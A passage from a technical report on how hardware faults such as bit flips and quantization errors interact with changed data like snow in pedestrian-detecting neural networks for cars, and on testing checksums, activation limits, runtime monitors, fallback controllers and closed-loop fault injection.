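The best measurements for the second part come from Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*. They studied quantization, which rounds a network's numbers to store them in fewer bits. Rounding is a design choice rather than a hardware fault, but it introduces small errors throughout the network.

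The team ran a vision transformer on 5,000 photographs, first clean and then with the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The margin fell 46%, from 3.78 to 2.05, while the size of the rounding error changed by at most 3.2%. Yet rounding caused many more misclassifications on the corrupted images. With 8-bit numbers, the share of images that the network classified correctly before rounding and wrongly afterwards rose from 1.1% on clean images to 3.8% on corrupted ones. With 3-bit numbers, it rose from 10.2% to 29.7%.

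The team's accuracies also provide all four cells of a factorial test:

| Number format | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Loss from rounding, clean | Loss from rounding, corrupted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 84.3% | 55.6% | | | |
| 8-bit | 84.1% | 54.4% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6-bit | 82.7% | 47.7% | 1.6 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| 4-bit | 82.9% | 47.3% | 1.4 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 3-bit | 76.8% | 28.4% | 7.5 | 27.2 | 19.7 |

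The interaction depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits. Cha and colleagues used one rounding method for 8 and 6 bits and another for 4 and 3 bits. When they used the second method at 6 bits, accuracy on corrupted images was 54.8%, 0.8 points below the 32-bit network's. Most of the 6.3-point interaction therefore came from the rounding method, so an evaluator needs to test the exact version of the network that will run in the car.

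Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, found similar interactions when they rounded only the weights, to 4 bits. In a small transformer called DeiT-s, this lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on clean photographs and 5.6 points on photographs with severely altered contrast. In a test of different visual styles, accuracy did not fall on familiar styles but fell 4.0 points on sketches, a style left out of training. These are among the worst cases in the study.

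In the same study, rounding seemed to have almost no effect on the convolutional network ResNet50, even on noisy images. But the procedure evidently left most of ResNet50's weights unrounded, since its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, while that of DeiT-s shrank from 84.2 to 26.2. This result is therefore weak evidence that convolutional networks avoid the problem.

#### A second route to an interaction

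Changed data can also alter the size of the error, because a network multiplies each weight error by an input. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a linear model whose rounding errors are spread evenly between −φ/2 and φ/2. If the change in the data adds an independent random disturbance δ to an input *x* with zero mean, rounding increases the expected squared error of each output by

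φ²/12 × (E‖x‖² + E‖δ‖²)

The second term is the interaction, which arises without any decision or margin and grows with the disturbance. However, some shifts, such as fog and low contrast, can shrink the values that reach a layer instead of adding to the input, and a weight error then does less damage. In the transformer that Cha and colleagues tested, the corruptions slightly reduced the overall size of the intermediate values in the later layers, so a narrower margin is the more likely explanation there.

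### Large errors and answers that are already wrong

The margin matters much less when an error is very large. Suppose that only two classes compete, that every image has the margin measured by Cha and colleagues, and that the error in the gap follows a bell curve centred on zero. The chance that the error reverses the order of the two classes is then as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Changed answers, margin 3.78 | Changed answers, margin 2.05 | Difference |
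|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 17% | 30% | 13 points |
| 100 | 48.5% | 49.2% | 0.7 points |

Small errors have by far the largest relative increase, but medium-sized errors have the largest absolute increase. A very large error makes the order of the two classes almost random, regardless of the margin between them.

A fault also can't lower accuracy on inputs the network already gets wrong, which limits accuracy as a measure. Suppose a fault makes a ten-class network guess at random, leaving it 10% accurate. Accuracy falls 85 points on familiar data, from 95%, but only 75 points on changed data, from 85%, so the interaction is 75 − 85 = −10 points. If 3% of faults have this effect and the rest do nothing, the average interaction is −0.3 points. A fault can also correct a wrong answer, particularly one with a narrow margin.

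This matters for the most common fault-injection test, which flips random bits in 32-bit numbers. Most silent failures in this test probably come from flips of the top exponent bit, as they did in the language models that Chai and colleagues tested, and from errors too large for the margin to matter. Combining this test with snow might therefore show no harmful interaction, and that result would not apply to an 8-bit accelerator with smaller errors.

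The predictions below follow from the margin argument and are not experimental findings. They use the fault models chosen earlier for different parts of the hardware.

| Fault model | Predicted interaction in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One output of an 8-bit accelerator is off by 1 | Positive but tiny in points, even if the relative increase is large |
| Several mantissa bits flip at regularly spaced outputs | Positive, and probably the largest |
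| A middle bit flips in a 32-bit accumulator | Positive if the error is similar in size to the margin |
| The top exponent bit of a weight flips from 0 to 1 | Close to zero or negative |
| A large part of a layer becomes zero | Negative if the network can then only guess; otherwise uncertain |
| The program crashes | None in the crash rate, unless changed data alter the program's workload |

The predictions are more complicated for an object detector because it can both miss real objects and report false ones. Snow may lower the scores of real pedestrians towards the detection threshold and raise the scores of some background patches towards it. The same fault could then increase missed and false detections at different rates, so the interaction between fault and snow needs to be estimated separately for each.

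### Experiments that combine the two

Few published experiments combine hardware faults with changed data. The closest is *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, August 2026). It uses adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker alters slightly to cause a mistake, rather than images changed by natural conditions such as snow.

Dangarikar and Merkel trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits, including adversarially altered ones. They made versions with 0% to 80% of the weights pruned, then retrained them. To imitate permanent faults, they set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero and measured accuracy on clean and attacked images. They repeated the experiment with five networks.

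The following interactions, in percentage points, follow from the average accuracies they report for the stronger of their two attacks.

| Weights pruned | Loss from 40% faults, clean | Loss from 40% faults, attacked | Interaction at 40% faults | Interaction at 80% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9 | 30.7 | +2.8 | −6.7 |
| 20% | 17.5 | 21.2 | +3.7 | −5.8 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 10.2 | +5.5 | −6.8 |
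| 60% | 9.3 | 13.4 | +4.1 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 26.0 | 34.8 | +8.8 | −8.0 |

The change of sign fits the argument. With 40% of the weights at zero, the networks still work, and the faults reduce accuracy more on attacked images than on clean ones. With 80% at zero, accuracy is 11% to 13% on both kinds of image, close to guessing among ten digits. The loss is then larger on clean images because their accuracy was higher to begin with.

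The evidence is weak, though. At 40% faults, the standard deviation of accuracy across the five networks was as high as 31 points, far larger than any of the interactions. Some of that variation should cancel out because the clean and attacked results come from the same networks. The interactions are also positive at all five pruning levels under the weaker attack. But five small networks are too few to settle the question, and losing 40% of all weights is very different from a single soft error in a car.

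In an earlier experiment, hardware errors improved the classification of adversarial images. Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, lowered a chip's supply voltage until the chip made occasional calculation errors. These errors changed the labels of adversarial images much more often than those of ordinary images. On average, they restored the correct label for 50% to 55% of the adversarial images.

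The margin can explain both results. Many attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so the wrong class has only a narrow lead, which a small error can reverse. In Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment, adversarial training had left about 90% of the attacked images correctly classified before any fault, so faults could spoil many correct answers. An evaluator should therefore count spoiled and corrected answers separately, because a small net loss could hide many changes of both kinds.

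In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) applied memory faults and image corruptions to the same five networks, but treated them as separate cases. Memory faults typically changed a few intermediate values by a large amount, while noise, blur and low contrast changed many values slightly. If both occurred together, a very large fault would probably hide the effect of the image corruption, which again suggests that smaller faults are more interesting to combine with changed data.

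How well a network tolerates faults depends on the image it is processing, even among ordinary images. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) flipped random bits in an image classifier and in a YOLO detector running on images from a driving dataset. Accuracy fell sharply on some images and barely changed on others, and it tended to hold up better on simpler images. A fault-injection campaign on easy daytime images may therefore understate the risk on difficult ones.

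In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) define "synergistic" faults as those that arise when several causes interact, and note that earlier work considers such combinations only marginally. Their software can degrade camera images in 41 ways at graded severities. An evaluator could combine these degradations with bad weather or bit flips, but Possenti and colleagues don't measure any interactions.

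### Repeating fault tests after retraining

When drift makes a detector less accurate, its developers often retrain it on newer data. Retraining replaces the weights that the fault campaign tested. The effect of a bit flip depends on the stored value, which is why Bires and colleagues group faults by value.

Suppose retraining moves one of the network's scaling factors from 1.9 to 2.1. In 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of 1.9 gives NaN, which software can easily detect. Flipping the same bit of 2.1 gives a number extremely close to zero, which may only disable one feature and may go undetected. A small change from retraining can therefore make the same hardware fault harder to detect.

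Testing accuracy on clean data does not detect a loss of fault tolerance. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same image classifier with seven levels of random weight noise. The seven versions scored between 77.1% and 79.3% without noise at test time, but between 47.1% and 61.4% with strong weight noise. The version with the highest clean accuracy did worst under strong noise. Accuracy under strong noise also varied randomly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points across three runs of the same ordinary training recipe.

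This noise is modeled on analog chips, which store weights as physical conductances, so the figures do not apply directly to bit flips in a digital accelerator. Still, they show that two networks with almost the same test score can respond very differently to damaged weights.

Retraining can change fault tolerance in either direction. Dangarikar and Merkel found that adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower fault rates than ordinary ones. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) reports a similar loss on simulated analog hardware, even with clean images. By contrast, networks trained with injected faults in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) withstood up to three times as many faults as the originals. Developers who train this way but later retrain for snow without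 injecting faults could lose some of that protection.

If the chip and the way the software uses it stay the same, the evaluator can reuse the raw error rate measured in a neutron beam and the choice of fault model for the new network. The evaluator still needs to measure again what share of those errors causes a failure, which layers are most vulnerable, and how the faults interact with changed data. Injecting faults at the same sites in the old and new networks, and running both on the same images, makes a difference between them easier to detect. Protections calibrated on the old data also need checking.

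A component can also change without retraining. Cha and colleagues' method keeps all weights fixed but continually rescales intermediate values to suit the incoming images. Comparing weight files would show no difference, even though the values that a fault could corrupt have changed. The method also stores running averages, which fault tests should include because a corrupted average could affect many later images.

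### Choosing a small set of joint tests

Nine fault models, ten conditions and three severities make 270 combinations. At 4,600 injections each, the number needed earlier to show a failure share below one in 1,000, the full grid would take about 1.2 million injections, each on many images. An evaluator can reduce this in stages:

1. **Run the separate tests first.** They supply three of the four cells and show which conditions the car will not be allowed to drive in, so nobody needs to test those with faults.
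2. **Find the conditions with narrow margins.** The evaluator runs the healthy detector in each condition and counts the correctly detected pedestrians whose scores are just above the threshold. This needs no fault injection. Conditions with many such pedestrians go to the top of the list.
3. **Choose faults of different sizes.** One small, one medium and one very large error are enough to check whether the interaction follows the predicted pattern. A realistic permanent fault should be among them, because it is still there when the weather changes.
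4. **Add combinations with a common cause.** Wang and colleagues found a processor that made errors only above 59°C, so faults of that kind belong with hot days and strong sunlight. Treating heat and sunlight as independent would make the combination look rarer than it is.
5. **Search the sensitive layers first.** Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, rank a network's layers by how much accuracy injected faults cost, then concentrate later injections on the most sensitive ones. This is a quick way to find a harmful combination, but the resulting failure rate does not apply to the whole network.
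6. **Measure the worst combinations properly.** For each one, the evaluator runs all four cells with random faults from the whole network and enough images to estimate the interaction.

If there are more than two factors, an all-pairs design can reduce the number of tests needed to search for dangerous combinations. Four fault models, four kinds of weather, three light levels and three lens states give 144 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once. These tests can reveal a disastrous pair, but they can't reliably measure an interaction and may miss a failure that requires three particular settings together.

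Leaving out combinations carelessly can also make an interaction impossible to identify. Suppose an evaluator wants to study a fault, snow and darkness with four tests instead of eight, and uses darkness only when the fault and snow are both present or both absent. The evaluator then can't distinguish an effect of darkness from an interaction between the fault and snow, even though the tests look balanced, with each factor present in two of the four. The evaluator can instead run the four combinations of fault and snow at a fixed light level, then repeat them in darkness if the first results are concerning.

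## Testing monitors and protections

The tests so far measure how often the pedestrian detector fails. A car can tolerate some of those failures if another part corrects the error or detects it in time. Protections, such as error-correcting memory, remove or reduce errors. Runtime monitors check the detector as it runs and raise an alarm or trigger a fallback.

To test a safeguard, the evaluator runs the same faults and images with and without it, then counts the failures it stops, the failures it misses, the alarms it raises when nothing is wrong, and the correct results it spoils. Recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are justified, but neither measures how many correct results a protection spoils.

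### Error-correcting memory and repeated computation

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data. Each extra bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the mismatched groups reveal its position and the hardware flips it back. If two bits flip, the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. Three flips can look like one flip somewhere else, so the hardware may change a fourth, correct bit and report that it corrected the error.

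The evaluator therefore injects one, two and three flips per word, and checks that the car's software receives the alarm for two. It also matters which parts of the chip have this protection. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) reports that designers typically protect only selected memory blocks because of the overhead. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the multiply-and-add units of accelerators have no such codes.

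Running a calculation twice can reveal an error, and running it three times allows a majority vote to correct it, but this takes two or three times as much computation. If every run uses the same circuit, a permanent fault may produce the same wrong answer each time. Using separate chips avoids this problem, but the evaluator should still inject faults into the parts the runs share, such as the image buffer, the stored weights and the circuit that compares the answers.

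### Checksums

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test each multiplication at a small fraction of its cost. Suppose the chip multiplies A by B to get C, with semicolons separating the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The same totals follow from A and the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, which reveals the error.

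*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a second checksum that locates the error by multiplying each entry in a row by its column number before adding. The second row should give 43 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 143 but gives 159, which is 16 too high. The first checksum was off by 8, and 16 ÷ 8 = 2, so the error is in column 2. Subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

Floating-point rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the software needs a tolerance, and a loose one hides small errors. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured about 80 million fault-free rows in a 16-bit format common in machine learning, then set the tolerance so that about one multiplication in a million would raise a false alarm. The check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none of 600 test cases with flips in the lowest mantissa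 bits.

Many of the missed errors may be harmless, but checks can also miss real defects. Khosla cites a test on 15 faulty machines in which checksums missed silent corruption on 14.

Checksums work better on the example car's accelerator because integer sums have no rounding. They could catch even errors of exactly 1, the most common kind in the edge TPU's beam tests, if the error is already in the 32-bit sums before the chip rounds them to 8 bits. But they miss a flipped bit in a weight if the software calculates the expected total from the corrupted weight. The software should calculate the totals for the weights from a clean copy, and the test should flip bits in stored weights as well as in results.

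### Limits on activation values

Activation range supervision relies on the fact that the most damaging bit flips create huge values. Before deployment, software runs the network on training images and records the smallest and largest value in each layer. In use, an extra step after the layer replaces any value outside these limits. Geissler and colleagues compared several replacements in 2021, including:

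- **Ranger**, which moves the value to the nearest limit.
- **Clipper**, which replaces it with zero.
- **Backflip**, which uses the size of the faulty value to guess what it was before the flip.

The tests used three image classifiers with 32-bit numbers. After ten flips in the sign and exponent bits of the weights, the classifiers mislabeled at least half of the images they had previously classified correctly. Clipper and Backflip reduced this to about 1% or less, while Ranger gave much weaker protection. When the limits were used only to detect single flips, recall was about 99% or higher. Precision was also above 99% for flips in weights, but it was 82% to 98% for flips in intermediate values, because some images with out-of-range values still got the right label.

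The team also tested a classifier on traffic camera images. The most common dangerous confusion from weight faults was labelling a pedestrian as a car, and Clipper or Backflip prevented more than 99% of these cases.

Syed and colleagues found that limits placed only after activation functions left many errors in transformer detectors, so they added limits to the linear layers inside the attention blocks. In one detector, this reduced faulty detections to nearly 0% for bit flips in intermediate values and to less than about 3% for bit flips in weights. A second detector needed a mixture of Clipper and Ranger, which reduced faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for bit flips in intermediate values. Their method also turns NaN and infinity into zero. The evaluator should check that the software still reports these values, because otherwise the protection could turn a detected error into a silent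 one.

*Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) found that range limits offered the best trade-off among five software protections. The two main versions added at most 3.5% and 7.5% to the running time. But how well a protection works depends on the type of fault, as Esposito and colleagues also found. With a method that caps values at 6, one network's accuracy fell by up to 13% under bit flips in the weights and by more than 35% under errors that imitate faulty arithmetic units.

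Range limits work best against very large errors. They don't catch an 8-bit output that is off by 1 or a value that becomes zero, because both stay within the limits. In the NVIDIA team's GPU simulation, half of the corrupted values became zero.

#### Why limits can misfire when data change

A recorded maximum is only the largest value seen so far. Geissler and colleagues set their limits for one photo dataset using the maximums from about 143,000 images. If new images come from the same distribution, the next one has about a one in 143,000 chance of exceeding the maximum in any given layer. With 50 protected layers, up to 0.035% of healthy images would trigger a limit, or about 13 an hour at ten images a second. They saw no healthy images trigger a limit in their fault-free tests, but each test set had only about 1,000 images.

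Data drift can make these events much more common. Suppose low sun on a wet coat raises the value that represents an upright figure to 52, above its limit of 45. Ranger lowers the value to 45, which probably changes little, but Clipper sets it to zero, removing the strongest evidence of a pedestrian. Clipper, the better protection against hardware faults, may therefore do more harm under drift. Fog may instead shrink the normal values, so that faulty ones can be further above normal without exceeding the limit.

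These effects follow from how the limits work, but neither Geissler and colleagues nor Syed and colleagues tested for them. To check for them, the evaluator can run the healthy detector on changed data with and without the limits and compare the pedestrians it misses in each case.

### One monitor for memory faults and bad images

A maximum also misses most input corruptions, because they rarely produce an extreme value. In 2023, Geissler and colleagues published a monitor that covers both cases:

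1. It adds up the values in each feature map of a layer.
2. It sorts these sums and records 11 markers: the smallest, the largest and the nine steps of ten percentiles in between.
3. It compares each marker with its range on fault-free training images and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.
4. It passes the scores to a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions fitted to labelled examples.

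Memory faults mostly moved the top marker a long way, while input corruptions moved many markers a little. One tree could therefore detect both and tell them apart. This is useful because reloading the weights can repair a memory fault but not a blurred image.

The team tested two image classifiers and three object detectors, running each detector on two image collections. They disturbed the images with noise, blur or reduced contrast at three strengths, or flipped single bits in memory. The monitor had to recognise when a disturbance changed a classifier's label or made a detector miss more objects or report more false ones. Random flips had these effects only about 1% to 3% of the time, so the team ran extra tests that flipped only the top three exponent bits.

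With all markers, precision was 96% to 98% and recall was 98% to 99%. Two to four markers from two or three layers worked nearly as well, with about 96% precision and 98% recall in the best detector. Usually, one of these layers had to be near the end of the network, where errors from any earlier layer can show up, and another in the first half, to help recognise bad images. The version with fewer markers increased running time by 0.3% to 1.6% for the object detectors, but by 54% for AlexNet, a much smaller network.

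The monitor's most common mistake was a false noise alarm. In the classifier ResNet50, about a quarter of the noise alarms were false. The monitor was also weaker at catching memory faults, missing more than 9% of them in one detector.

Because each disturbance was a separate class, the results don't show what happens when a bit flips while the input image is noisy. The team also trained and tested the tree on the same kinds of disturbance, so snow or a dirty lens could give a different result.

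### How false alarms add up

Precision depends on how common failures are in the test. About two thirds of the data in the 2023 study were faulty, whereas almost every frame on the road is free of hardware faults. Geissler and colleagues report that 99.6% to 99.8% of negative cases raised no alarm, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. At ten frames a second, this gives

10 × 3,600 × 0.003 = 108 false alarms an hour

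Suppose real faults corrupt one frame in 100,000, or about one every three hours. The monitor would raise about 300 false alarms between faults, so its precision would be about 0.3% instead of 96%, even though the monitor had not changed.

The real false-alarm rate may be higher still, because the reported figures are averages over separate fault classes. If the test data had 200 faulty images for every 100 fault-free ones, a recall of 98% would give 196 correct alarms, and a precision of 96% would then imply about 8 false ones. The monitor would therefore have raised an alarm on about 8% of fault-free images, which would mean about 2,900 false alarms an hour.

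Waiting for three alarms in a row may prevent fewer false alarms than the per-frame rate suggests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and an odd-looking wall may set off the alarm in all of them. If frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per frame would produce three in a row only once in about 1,000 hours. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

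Evaluators should therefore measure false alarms on continuous drives. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robot monitoring, counts false alarms per run instead of per frame and also records how early the monitor detects a failure. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in their 100 ordinary drives, but calculated that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of drives. If each drive lasted one minute, that rate would mean about two false alarms an hour. Under the same 99% bound used for rare hardware failures, showing that the rate is below one false alarm per 1,000 hours takes about 4,600 hours without one.

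The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Leaving a larger gap to the car ahead is a minor nuisance, but braking hard in front of a lorry creates a new hazard. Lin and Lee add that overcautious medical monitors have caused alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting to alarms, and have endangered patients.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a runway detector for landing aircraft to distinguish three kinds of monitor:

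- **Operational-domain monitors** check whether the system is within its specified conditions, such as speed, weather or image brightness.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors** check whether an input differs from the training data.
- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** look for inputs on which this particular network will fail, however familiar they are.

A common out-of-distribution monitor stores the network's feature vectors for training images and measures how far a new image's vector is from its nearest neighbours among them. It judges one input at a time, unlike drift tests that compare batches from a fleet. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, which at ten frames a second would still cause 1,800 false alarms an hour if every image were familiar.

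Dario and colleagues also stress that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. Suppose the pedestrian detector handles 950 of 1,000 dry frames correctly and 850 of 1,000 snowy ones. A monitor that flags every snowy frame and no dry ones catches the 150 failures in snow but misses the 50 in dry weather, and 85% of its alarms are unnecessary. The evaluator therefore has to record whether the detector was wrong on each frame, as well as whether the frame was unusual.

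Test results also depend on which images count as "familiar". *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a "full-spectrum" test, which counts known objects as familiar even when their appearance has changed, and penalises a monitor that rejects them. This is the right test for a car that should keep driving in light snow.

### Predicting danger instead

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor should predict danger instead of unfamiliarity. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the movements were very unlike those in training but the pole stayed up, so an alarm for unfamiliar movements would have been pointless.

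They then built a monitor for simulated racing cars. From the car's last five states, it predicts the next five and calculates the clearance, meaning the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. Predictions can be wrong, particularly in new conditions, so the monitor needs a safety margin. *Adaptive conformal prediction* sets the margin from past errors, in these steps:

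1. Once the five steps have passed, the monitor subtracts the actual clearance from the predicted one. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
2. It adds the error to a list and sets the margin *C* so that a share 1 − δ_t of the errors on the list are no larger than *C*. The value of δ_t starts at 0.1, so the margin initially covers 90% of them.
3. It sets e_t to 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss), and to 0 otherwise.
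4. It updates δ_t with the formula

   δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

   where δ = 0.1 is the target share of misses and γ = 0.005 controls the speed of adjustment.
5. It raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than *C*.

A miss lowers δ_t from 0.1 to 0.0955, which tends to widen the next margin. Each success raises δ_t by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. So in the long run, one prediction in ten is a miss, however the data change. If the predicted clearance is 0.25 metres, a margin of 0.2 metres triggers no alarm, but if several misses widen the margin to 0.3 metres, it triggers one.

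With these settings, the average share of misses after *T* steps is at most 0.1 + 21/*T*. The bound is 20.5% after 200 steps, the length of the longest run in one of the tests, and 11% after 2,100 steps. Because it limits only the average over time, it would still hold if every miss occurred in a sharp corner, where a miss is most dangerous.

Wide margins cause false alarms. To reduce these alarms, Lin and colleagues saved the badly predicted movements, trained extra predictors on them, and had the monitor use the predictor that best matched the current movement. Each cell below gives recall, then precision.

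| Changed condition | Prediction only | With adaptive margin | With margin and extra predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 laser distance readings missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Noisy distance readings | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

The complete monitor raised alarms almost the full five steps ahead on average. But when readings were missing, most of the improvement came from the extra predictors, which first need data from the new condition. With five other cars, 41% of the alarms were false.

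#### The case for abstaining

Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the exact position of every obstacle. If the pedestrian detector misses a person, the monitor cannot predict a collision with them. Such misses are more likely on unfamiliar images, where the failure rate measured before deployment may no longer apply. This is the main reason to keep an unfamiliarity alarm, and Dario and colleagues note that EASA and other safety authorities also emphasise the need for one.

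Abstaining also has little downside in some settings, such as a hospital where the system can pass an unusual scan to a radiologist. But if a car is on a motorway and its driver is not paying attention, nobody is ready to take over, which is why Lin and Lee object to methods that only detect a shift and then abstain.

A sensible compromise for the car is to take mild measures, such as slowing down, when images are unfamiliar, and to brake hard only when danger is predicted. *ReAP* (2026) offers some support for combining monitors, although it pairs danger prediction with a detector of failures already under way, not of unfamiliar images. In robot tasks such as folding cloth and stacking plates, the predictor did about as well as the failure detector or better. The best results came from raising an alarm whenever either monitor signalled a problem.

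### A simpler fallback controller

An alarm helps only if a safe response follows. Yang and Wang list three such responses: stopping safely, switching to a backup, and continuing with reduced performance. The *Simplex architecture* is a design for switching to a backup. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simple, trusted controller while the simple controller can still recover the system.

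In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a monitor and a fallback for a small rover steered by a neural network. Both rely only on LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance, so camera glare cannot affect them. They also run in a separate software environment. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it.

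The team tested the fallback by making the complex controller behave unsafely. They commanded the rover to drive towards an obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and the fallback prevented a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they doubled the network's speed commands, the fallback limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

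Their second system, a motor-driven pendulum, shows why the evaluator should also test the switch back. The fallback takes over when an instability index reaches 1 but keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the controllers.

Timing also needs a long test. The pendulum's control loop had 4 milliseconds per cycle, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 cycles last only 40 seconds, so a longer run might include a late cycle. The monitor checks for late answers, and the evaluator can deliberately delay an answer to confirm that the fallback takes over.

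### Faults inside the monitor

Bit flips can also corrupt a monitor's own constants. Suppose a Clipper limit of 45 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping its top exponent bit changes the limit to about 1.3 × 10^(−37), so Clipper sets practically every positive value in the layer to zero. Flipping the next exponent bit instead changes the limit to about 8.3 × 10^20, so Clipper removes only the most extreme values. This second fault changes nothing in normal driving, so nobody notices it until another fault occurs and the protection fails.

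Programming mistakes can be just as hard to notice. When a fault made Khosla's checksum difference infinite or undefined (NaN), the comparison with the tolerance came out false, and the analysis code recorded no detection. This mistake lowered some measured detection rates by up to 14 percentage points. In the 2023 monitor by Geissler and colleagues, summing the feature maps produced NaN or infinity in 0.2% to 5.1% of cases. The software should treat NaN and infinite values as alarms.

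A fault-injection campaign should include faults in the monitor's limits, stored checksums, error lists and alarm signal. A car can also test the monitor each time it starts by giving the monitor a stored faulty example and checking that the alarm reaches the braking software.

### Failures that the monitor shares with the detector

A monitor adds little if it fails on the same images as the detector. Suppose the detector misses 100 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, and the monitor overlooks 5% of failures in a general test. If their errors were independent, both would miss 5 pedestrians. But if the monitor uses the same camera and overlooks 40 of the 100 in snow, the combined failure rate is eight times as high. The evaluator should therefore measure the monitor's recall on the detector's actual failures, separately for each condition.

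Yang and Wang's monitor caught 29 of the 31 violations in their difficult drives. It missed the two confident misclassifications because no rule covered them. They propose a rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. The software can look up what the object really is in a simulator, but on the road it would need another sensor to find out.

Even a separate sensor doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the fallback on the same chip, so a fault in the chip's power supply could stop both. Heavy snow can impair a camera and a LiDAR together. The evaluator should test these causes by cutting the common power supply or covering both sensors, and check that the car still reaches a safe state.

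## Testing the whole system in a closed loop

Most of the tests so far measure only the pedestrian detector's output. Whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision also depends on the rest of the car and on how far away the pedestrian is. The hardware budget in FIT includes an assumed value of 10% for the share of altered detections that are dangerous, and a closed-loop test can measure that share. In such a test, the software drives a simulated or real car, and every steering or braking command changes the images the camera captures next. Recorded images can't show this effect, because the recorded car follows the same path whatever the detector outputs.

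### How a car hides some errors and amplifies others

At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car moves 46 cm between two images. If a pedestrian's bounding box is missing from one frame, the tracking software usually keeps the last known position, and the next frame restores the box. But it often waits for several detections in a row before it accepts a new object, so the same gap can delay braking if it comes just as the pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

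Sensor fusion combines camera, radar and LiDAR data, so it can mask an error in one sensor if the others still detect the object, but not a fault in the fusion software itself or in the commands the car calculates afterwards.

Smoothing works better against brief errors than lasting ones. Suppose the software estimates the distance to a pedestrian as 80% of its previous estimate plus 20% of the new measurement. A 10-metre error in one frame shifts the estimate by 2 metres, and five frames later less than 0.7 metres of that remains. A 2-metre error in every frame is smaller, but after ten frames it shifts the estimate by 1.8 metres.

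Small errors can also add up in the car's movement. If the steering software misjudges the car's direction by 1° at 50 km/h, the car drifts sideways by 24 cm a second. Unless something corrects it, the car is 80 cm off course after 3.3 seconds, even though no single output looked alarming.

### DriveFI

Early closed-loop tools could inject faults but offered little help in choosing them. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that corrupts the camera images, network weights, commands or timing of a simulated car. It reports the share of journeys the car completes, the traffic violations per kilometre, and the time between a fault and the violation it causes. Delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds, significantly increased violations. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) added faults in the car's hardware as well as its software. According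 to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Kayotee can flip bits directly in the state of the GPU and CPU and trace how the errors spread.

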